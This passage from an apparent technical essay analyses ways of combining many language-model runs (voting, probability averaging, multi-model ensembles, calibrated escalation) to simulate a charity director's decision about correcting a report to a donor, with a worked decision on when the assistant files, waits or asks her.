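$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_k = a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The vote estimates which answer is the most common over all the chains the model might write. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, which may be unusual. In the earlier example, it always ended in rejection, whereas a large enough vote would almost always return "approve".

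The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that voting works because many reasoning paths lead to the correct answer, while mistaken paths tend to lead to different wrong answers. If a model solves a mathematics problem in only 40% of its chains, and no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the correct answer will win nearly every vote among twenty chains.

One of voting's main advantages in mathematics is that the right answer can win even when most runs are wrong, because the wrong answers differ. The charity can't count on this, because the donor question has only two possible verdicts. If 40% of the runs reach the right verdict, the other 60% all vote for the same wrong one.

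Voting also adds less when models already solve most problems. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off after a few samples and sometimes turn into losses, and recommends keeping the method for hard problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) included two models that could switch reasoning on or off with the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

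Errors are harder to outvote when samples share the same wrong answer, but reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics benchmark, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample made, whether or not the model reasoned. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

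### Majority-vote arithmetic

Let $p$ be the probability that one run ends in approval. If the runs are independent and $n$ is odd, the probability that most of them approve is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For a true approval rate of 60%, this gives:

| Runs in each vote | Chance that the vote is "approve" | Chance that two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
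| 11 | 75% | 63% |
| 21 | 83% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

An operator who takes a vote of 101 runs today and again tomorrow will almost always get the same verdict. But the individual runs still split about 60 to 40, and someone who sees only the winning verdict can't tell that from a 99 to 1 split. The charity should report the count along with the verdict.

Voting takes many more runs when the split is close. At an approval rate of 52%, the vote would need about 2,600 runs to return "approve" 98% of the time.

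### When the majority is the wrong answer

Voting works well if each run is a noisy estimate of one settled answer. Suppose every sound reflection would lead the director to approve, and each run predicts approval 60% of the time. The rejections are then mistakes, and a majority vote of 101 runs gives the right verdict 98% of the time.

Suppose the simulation is faithful and 40% of the director's reflections would end in rejection. A vote over many samples would still find her most likely verdict, so it suits a charity that chose that target. But reporting the result as what she would conclude would be misleading, because she would often conclude the opposite. Voting also discards the scores, so it can favor an action with a low mean score.

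Voting lowers accuracy when most runs share an error. Suppose the director would reject the disclosure because of her promise to the board, but the prompt omits the promise and 60% of runs approve. A single run is then right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 runs 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 runs 2% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes a model less likely to answer correctly. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 hardest GPQA science questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a vote of 64 lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses, though less common. If the right answer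 appears in only 10% of samples, voting can lose at most 10 points on that question, but it can gain 50 or more on a question where the right answer is only narrowly the most common.

These models were weak at the task, so voting should backfire less often with current models. The charity still can't rely on strong agreement to show that the majority is right. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

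### Averaging the probabilities of a judgment

For a single judgment, the charity may not need to sample. If the provider reports token probabilities, one call shows that "approve" has a probability of 0.60. Twenty sampled verdicts would estimate the same probability with a standard error of 0.11.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how best to use such probabilities. GPT-4o and three small open models judged pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already picked the better one. The models scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both together, or picked one. The paper compared the mode (the most probable judgment, which greedy decoding returns) with the mean (the average of all possible judgments, weighted by probability).

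Suppose the charity's judge gives these probabilities to three scores for telling the donor and three for waiting:

| Action | Probabilities of the scores | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the donor | 40: 0.3, 50: 0.3, 60: 0.4 | 60 | 51 |
| Wait for the director | 50: 0.1, 60: 0.5, 70: 0.4 | 60 | 63 |

The modes tie, but the means favor waiting.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 cases that Wang, Zhang and Choi compared. When GPT-4o scored answers separately without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs where the mode gave both answers the same score. These ties made up 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the mean picked the better answer in about 70%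 of them. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Probabilities also help when the order of the options matters. When Llama compared two answers directly and could declare a tie, its verdict often changed when the answers were swapped. Combining the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner was 73.1% accurate, compared with 56.7% for picking a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts. The charity could likewise combine the probabilities from its batches that list "approve" and "reject" in opposite orders.

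Another variant lowered each answer's mean score according to how far its scores tended to fall below that mean. This risk-averse rule improved accuracy by only about half a point, but it suits decisions like the one about the bridge, where a small chance of a very low score matters. It can't protect against a danger the model never considers.

Asking for a short explanation before the score made the judges' distributions much narrower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039. But when the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, judges that skipped the explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. The explanation helped small models when they had to pick between two answers directly.

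Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation with greedy decoding and read the probabilities at the end of it. They therefore measured only the uncertainty left within that run, which doesn't show whether different chains of thought would agree. If the charity wants the simulation to include the director's reasoning, it has to sample several chains and average their final probabilities.

The spread of a model's judgment is a weak indicator of whether people disagree. For GPT-4o, the correlation between this spread and disagreement among human judges was 0.19 to 0.27 on one dataset. On another, it was 0.24 to 0.36 for qualities such as correctness and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

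The method needs token probabilities, which not every provider reports. If they aren't available, the charity can average sampled scores instead. OpenAI returned only the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and when the model scored answers from 1 to 99 without an explanation, those tokens covered only about 90% of the probability. The model was also much more likely to give multiples of five, so a gap between 60 and 62 on the charity's scale may mean very little.

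### What repeated calls buy

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the accuracy gain and cost of such averaging. In each of 1,753 examples, a judge scored four answers from 1 to 10 to pick the best. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time with one call per answer and 81.5% of the time with scores averaged over eight calls. The cost rose fivefold instead of eightfold because the provider charged for each prompt only once. About 70% of the gain came from the first three calls.

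The improvement depends heavily on counting every tie as wrong. Ties fell from 20.4% of examples with one call to 4.5% with eight. Among examples with a clear winner, the judge was right about 90% of the time with one call and 85% with eight, presumably because the extra calls broke ties in the closest cases. If every tie with one call was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised accuracy to 81.9%, about the same as with eight calls. The true benefit of averaging is therefore probably smaller than ten points, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

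The charity's case is similar when telling the donor and waiting both score 60. Averaging would put one option ahead, but possibly by a point or less.

Even at a requested temperature of zero, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1% with eight calls. Cheaper models gained the most. GPT-5.4 mini improved by 14.4 points to 79.2%, at 1.2 times the cost of a single round of calls to the full model. An operator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with several calls to a small model than with one call to a large one, if the small model can interpret the question correctly.

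Adding one sentence to the prompt about what makes a good answer raised the full model's accuracy by 3 points with one call and by 2.1 points with eight, at almost no cost. The paper describes its results as "noise control, not new judgment". If the charity's prompt omits the promise to the board, adding a sentence about it will help more than any number of extra calls.

Lail and Markham also found that a judge's scores varied more on a wrong judgment than on a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had switched reasoning off, so repeated calls may help less for models that reason.

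### Combining different models

Rerunning one model repeats its systematic errors. Another model may have different ones, so averaging the outputs of both can remove errors that averaging reruns would not. This is the reason to use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of different models or prompts.

Judges can differ widely in the scores they give. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer 80 questions and score their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.02 when Qwen was the judge and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Depending on the judge, three different models came first. The variance between judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, which would be about 42 to 117 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model variance of 40 in the charity's worked example is at the low end. Much of this variance comes from some judges being stricter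 overall than others, which cancels when the charity compares the scores of two actions.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend using the judges in rotation so that each scores equally often. With twenty calls and four models, the charity would make five calls to each. If it picked a model at random for every call, the strictest might get eight calls and the most lenient two, which would pull the average down. In their tests, rotation reduced the variance of the average by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment, at the same cost.

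Rotation recovers the average opinion of the panel, but a bias that all the judges share stays in that average. The earlier variance formula for the crossed design also leaves shared errors out. Suppose that, across questions like the charity's, the errors shared by all models have a variance of 60 and the errors particular to one model have a variance of 40. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of $60/(60+40) = 0.6$. Averaging over $M$ models leaves a squared error of

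$$60 + \frac{40}{M},$$

before any effects of wording or run noise. One model leaves 100, three leave 73 and ten leave 64. No number of models brings it below 60.

The effective number of independent models expresses the same limit. If $n$ models are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth only 1.4 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.7 here.

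### How often models share errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate on the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, using the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. Nine models from seven companies had an average error correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

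Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people who labelled the sentences often disagreed. But on RewardBench, where ambiguity is less of a problem, the correlation was 0.44.

Newer and more accurate models do not seem to make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time instead of 93.3%. The 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about thirty errors.

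Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the errors of weaker models, and the correlation on these pairs hardly changed. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise mainly from strong models getting the easy questions right and failing together on the hard ones, but Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, in a comparison that included 349 models from one leaderboard.

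The charity can't calculate this correlation from its runs alone, because it would need to know which verdicts are wrong. Until it has enough of the director's own answers to check the verdicts against, a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 is a reasonable assumption. Four models would then be equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.8 independent ones.

### Whether other models can simulate the director

One objection to ensembles is that the charity may already be using the best available simulator of this director. A less capable model might misread the grant agreement or ignore what her emails reveal about her, and its errors would enter the average.

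Suppose the best model has a typical error of $\sigma$ and another has a typical error of $r\sigma$. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, a plain average of the two has a smaller typical error than the best model alone only when

$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3.$$

If the two models' errors are independent, averaging in the other model helps as long as its typical error is less than 73% larger than the first model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the limit is 26%. At that correlation, the average of two models that are typically off by 10 and 15 points would be off by about 11, so the charity would do better with the first model alone. Even the best possible weighting would reduce the error only from 10 points to 9.9.

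An ensemble can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Kohli's tests, the best judge clearly beat the panel on three datasets and tied with it on the fourth. But finding the best model requires checking the models' answers, and a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

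Ensembles can also beat their best member. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert graders by up to 0.15 over the best of the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain came when the models had the full grading context, so the charity would want to give every model all its material on the director.

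Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones. On RewardBench, where the small models were far less accurate, the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a set of safety comparisons, where the accuracy gap was much smaller, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. That difference is only ten of 300 pairs, but it is what we would expect from the inequality.

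Questions of preference may be harder for ensembles than questions of fact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared an ensemble of general-purpose language models with a small model trained on preference data. The ensemble did better on a test of objective correctness, but the trained model predicted human preferences more accurately (79.8% versus 75.7%). For predicting preferences, training on preference data apparently helped more than combining general-purpose models.

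None of these studies simulated one particular person, so the charity has to run its own test. It can give each model the twenty bookkeeping questions that the director has already answered and leave out any model that does badly. Twenty questions are too few to rank the remaining models, because an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

### Comparing four uses of twenty calls

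The charity could also let several copies of the model debate before they vote. If five copies each answer and then revise once, a debate takes ten calls, so twenty calls are enough for only two debates. As the martingale result showed, copies that only count one another's answers will not improve on their starting average.

A debate can also make agreement look stronger than it is. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes majority vote, a judge's decision and consensus as common ways to settle a debate. Under consensus, the discussion continues until nobody disagrees or it reaches a fixed limit. A unanimous verdict may therefore reflect the stopping rule rather than the quality of the arguments.

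To test debates, the charity can run them on the questions the director has already answered and count how often they correct a wrong initial vote and how often they overturn a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these changes rescues and regressions.

For the other methods, the components in the worked example give the expected squared error: 60 for errors that all models share, 40 for the model, 20 for the wording and 100 for the run. The expected squared error of a single call is the sum of all four, 220.

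| Use of twenty calls | Expected squared error | What it reduces | What it leaves | What the final answer conceals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun one model with one prompt | 125 | Noise between runs | Effects of the wording and the model, shared errors | How the runs split |
| One model, five prompts, four runs each | 109 | Run noise, effects of wording | The model's own errors, shared errors | Whether one prompt asked a different question |
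| Four models, one prompt, five runs each | 95 | Run noise, errors particular to one model | Effects of wording, shared errors | Which models disagreed, and whether they were the better simulators |
| Two debates between five copies of one model | Has to be measured | Disagreement within a debate, and mistakes that the arguments expose | Differences between debates, effects of the wording and the model, shared errors | How the copies would have voted before the discussion |

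Varying both the prompts and the models, with one run for each of the twenty combinations, reduces the expected squared error to 79, of which 60 comes from shared errors. This assumes that the four models are equally good at simulating the director. If three of them are much worse than the fourth, the charity should vary only the prompts and use the best model for every run.

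## Deciding what to do when runs still disagree

Suppose the charity runs each combination of four models and five prompts once, and the verdicts still split 12–8. The assistant can't avoid a decision, because saying nothing to the donor is also something the director might approve or reject. It has five main options:

| Rule | When the spread supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the mean score | The director has one settled rating, and the runs are uncertain estimates of it | A few carelessly extreme scores can change the decision |
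| Act on the majority verdict | She has a settled verdict, the runs make random mistakes about it, and both kinds of mistake are about equally bad | It ignores how much is at stake |
| Act only where the runs agree | Her values may not settle the question | Many questions stay undecided, and a few faulty runs can block something she would clearly want |
| Ask the director | The runs disagree about something that she knows or has the right to decide | It takes her time, and she will usually give a quick answer instead of a reflective one |
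| Keep options open | The charity can't tell why the runs disagree | The action may be second best whatever she would conclude, and options can expire |

### Unknown answers and missing answers

If the director has a settled view that the assistant doesn't know, there is a good argument for acting on the mean. *Moral Uncertainty* (William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, 2020) compares that approach with one that resembles a majority vote. In its example, someone has 51% confidence in one moral theory and 49% in another. Under the first theory, option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong. Under the second, A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. A is more likely to be permissible, but choosing it means accepting a 49% chance of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% chance of a slight one.

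The book argues for weighting an option's value under each theory by the probability of that theory, at least where the theories' values share a scale. This applies even though the right answer is already fixed. The thousandth digit of π is fixed too, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

Voting can also miss a good compromise. In another of the book's cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible choice, but nobody sure of either view would vote for it.

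All this assumes that there is an answer. *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams, 2013) considers what to do when there isn't one. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine from which a person called Omega will emerge. He can give up a last party now to make Omega rich. Giving up the party is worth 100 to Alpha if Omega is him and −100 if not, while having it is worth 10 if Omega is him and −90 if not. If the chance that Omega is Alpha is 50%, giving up the party has the higher expected value, 0 against −40. But if the machine changes Alpha so much that there is no fact about whether Omega is him, the four values are the same but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by.

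Williams defends a rule called Caprice, under which an action is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable way of settling the question. Under this rule, Alpha may invest or refuse. If the director's values left the donor question open in this sense, the assistant could likewise tell the donor or not, however the runs split. But in the published version, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Williams holds that such arbitrary choices constrain later ones, so an assistant that disclosed this error would have a reason to disclose a similar one next month.

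Under indeterminacy, Caprice rules out compromises like Susan's third option, which is best on neither view, though such a hedge can be the best choice under ignorance. The charity hasn't established how much of its split is due to ignorance. As long as the director may well have a settled view, the charity still has a reason to hedge.

Asking the director makes sense whether or not she has already made up her mind. If she has, she can say what her view is. If she is undecided, asking won't uncover an answer, and Williams notes in *Indeterminate Oughts* that gathering evidence seems out of place when someone already knows there is no fact to find. But she can still make the decision, and she has the authority to do so.

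### When the best score is partly luck

Acting on the mean also has a problem when there are many actions to choose from. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 letters to the donor and scores each with one run. Every letter deserves a 40, and the noise is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 65 on average, because the top-scoring letter is the one with the largest upward error.

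If $K$ equally good actions have noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and each gets $n$ runs, the winner's expected inflation is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 10$, this gives:

| Actions | Inflation with 1 run each (points) | Inflation with 25 runs each (points) |
|---|---|---|
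| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 6.5 |

Now suppose waiting for the director deserves a 45, which is more than any letter deserves. There is only one way to wait, so its score isn't inflated by picking the highest of many. With one run per letter, the highest-scoring letter appears to beat waiting by 20 points. With 25 runs per letter, or 2,500 calls, the two are tied on average.

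Drafting a single letter doesn't remove the problem if the assistant sends it only when it scores higher than waiting. A letter that is really 10 points worse than waiting would still be sent about 16% of the time, and in those cases its score would be about 15 points too high on average.

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and they confirmed in a 2007 correction that it shrinks as the true values move apart. If the letters' true scores also had a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of 100 letters would score about 35 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. The charity could therefore halve the lead before comparing the letter with waiting. With 25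 runs per letter, it could keep 96% of the lead.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a set of test questions. With 16 questions in the set, final scores on it were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

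The charity can do something similar by rescoring the winning letter with 25 fresh runs. Their average should be close to 40, which would show that waiting is better. But a more accurate score doesn't always lead to better choices. Over whole runs, the more cautious acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

Fresh runs of the same model also repeat its systematic error. Suppose the model overrates some letters and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the 100 letters. Even with unlimited runs, the winner's score would be inflated by about 12.5 points, because the search would find the letters the model overrates most. If a second model scored the winner, and its errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, about half the inflation would remain.

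A simulator that seems accurate overall may still choose poorly between actions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. The charity should therefore test its simulator on choices between actions, and have it compare the last few candidates directly.

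### Acting on the coherent parts

Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI relies on agreement instead of averages. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses "spread" for cases where the outcome of extrapolating someone's wishes is unpredictable, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The cause may be real randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to carry out, so spread includes both ignorance and some of what this reference calls indeterminacy. "Muddle" means self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't have one.

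Where spread is significant, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Making something specific happen requires more agreement than preventing it. If spread and muddle make the extrapolation too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. In a later remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that if reflection could reach several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them itself.

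Agreement here depends on how strong and clear the preferences are as well as how many runs share them, so it isn't the same as unanimity or a majority. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the charity example, eight firm rejections could be enough to stop a letter that twelve lukewarm runs approve, but eight firm approvals would not be enough to send one.

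The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, so applying it to one director is only an analogy. Yudkowsky also called these measures ad hoc. Before finishing the paper, he moved the rules about how much agreement an action needs from the AI's initial design to a set of possible later additions, but he kept the rule against forcing an answer.

He would allow a few attempts at defining what people want if the first produced no coherent answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues against making many, because after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. The same selection effect applies if the charity keeps rewriting its prompt until all twenty runs agree, since it might only have found a prompt that hides the disagreement.

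Doing nothing when runs disagree also has consequences. If the donor is about to renew the grant based on the wrong figures, an assistant that stays silent because its runs disagree has helped cause that. The Arbital page discusses a version of this problem in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, but refusing to deal with the person would be unhelpful. A helper could let them choose their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

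That works when the person can choose in time. When they can't, the charity should treat waiting as one more action, describe its consequences in the prompt and have the runs score it. If the runs disagree about waiting as much as they do about telling the donor, a rule of acting only on agreement doesn't determine which to do, so the charity has to compare the stakes.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

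An assistant that sometimes asks the director needs a rule for when to ask. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives one for language models that judge pairs of texts. If a cheap model's confidence in its judgment is too low, the question goes to a stronger model, and if no model's confidence is high enough, the system gives no judgment.

The method estimates confidence by simulating several people. It typically prompts the model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and averages the predicted probabilities. If the five simulated annotators prefer the first text with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the confidence is their average, 0.6. On one benchmark, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 9.5 percentage points with this method, compared with about 22 points when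 the researchers used the probability the model gave its answer or asked it how confident it was. The charity could imitate the method by giving each run a different selection of the director's past decisions.

The guarantee comes from a calibration set, a few hundred questions that people have already answered. The researchers start with a very strict confidence threshold and compute an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority above it. They then lower the threshold step by step for as long as that limit stays below a chosen rate $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

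$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In a test on chatbot answers with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$, the system judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. People also disagreed with one another more on the pairs that the system declined to judge, so its confidence reflected a real difference between the pairs.

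The guarantee applies to the average over the accepted questions, so it doesn't give a probability for the donor question. It also assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration set. The guarantee still held when the new answers came from models outside the calibration set, but moving from chatbot answers to a director's moral judgments is a much larger change.

Such a guarantee could not cover reflective verdicts that nobody has observed, because the theorem relies on comparing the judge's answers with recorded human answers. If the charity calibrated the judge on the director's quick answers, the guarantee would cover only agreement with her quick answers. Even then, the twenty past questions she has answered would be too few. To guarantee 90% agreement with $\delta = 0.1$, the charity would need at least 22 accepted questions if the judge made no mistakes,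 or 38 if it made one.

The director could do the three hours of reflection described in the charity's prompt. Doing this for 22 calibration questions would take her 66 hours. A guarantee based on her answers would cover her three-hour verdicts on similar questions, though the donor question may be too unusual to count as similar. A calibration set could include the longer reflection that Christiano imagined only if someone carried it out.

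When the runs split 12–8, the assistant's confidence is only 0.6. A system that aimed for 90% agreement would probably decline to judge and refer the question to the director.

### The decision about the donor

Suppose the director is away for a week, and the donor's deadline for correcting last year's report is Friday. The assistant can wait for her or interrupt her trip to ask. Whether it should tell the donor without asking her depends on whether she could undo that.

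In the reversible version, the donor's website accepts provisional corrections. Nobody at the donor reads them for fourteen days, and the charity can withdraw them until then. In the irreversible version, the assistant can only write directly to the donor's board, which might cancel the grant and close the programme. The prompt states these consequences, and the runs give the following average scores:

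| Action | Runs that approve of telling the donor (60%) | Runs that reject it (40%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a provisional correction | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Write to the board | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Wait for the director | 45 | 70 | 55 |
| Interrupt her and ask | 65 | 65 | 65 |

If the correction is reversible, the assistant should file it before Friday and leave the director a note explaining how to withdraw it. Filing this way has the highest mean score as long as the chance that she would approve is above 25%. The 95% interval for twelve approvals in twenty runs starts at 39%. That interval is too narrow because the runs share models and prompts, but a mistake would also do little harm. Even if the prompt had left out her promise to the board and she was certain to reject the disclosure, filing would score only 10 points less than waiting.

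If the message can't be undone, the assistant should interrupt her to ask. A majority vote would send the letter, but sending it has the lowest mean score of the three available actions. It would beat asking only if the chance of approval were above 81%, slightly above the interval's upper end of 78%. The stakes matter more than that small gap, because asking scores only 15 points lower than sending if she would have approved the letter, while sending scores 65 points lower than asking if she would have rejected it.

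Asking is not the best action in either column, so Caprice would forbid it if the charity knew that the director's values did not settle the question. The charity doesn't know that, and the director can settle it herself by deciding, so the assistant should send her the 12–8 count with the strongest argument on each side.

If nobody can reach her before Friday, the assistant should try someone else with authority over the accounts, such as her deputy. If that fails too, the choice is between waiting, which scores 55, and sending the letter, which scores 48. The letter would score higher if the chance of approval were above 67%, which is well within the interval, so the runs can't settle the choice. Waiting is still safer, because the charity can send a late correction but can't take back a letter the board has read.
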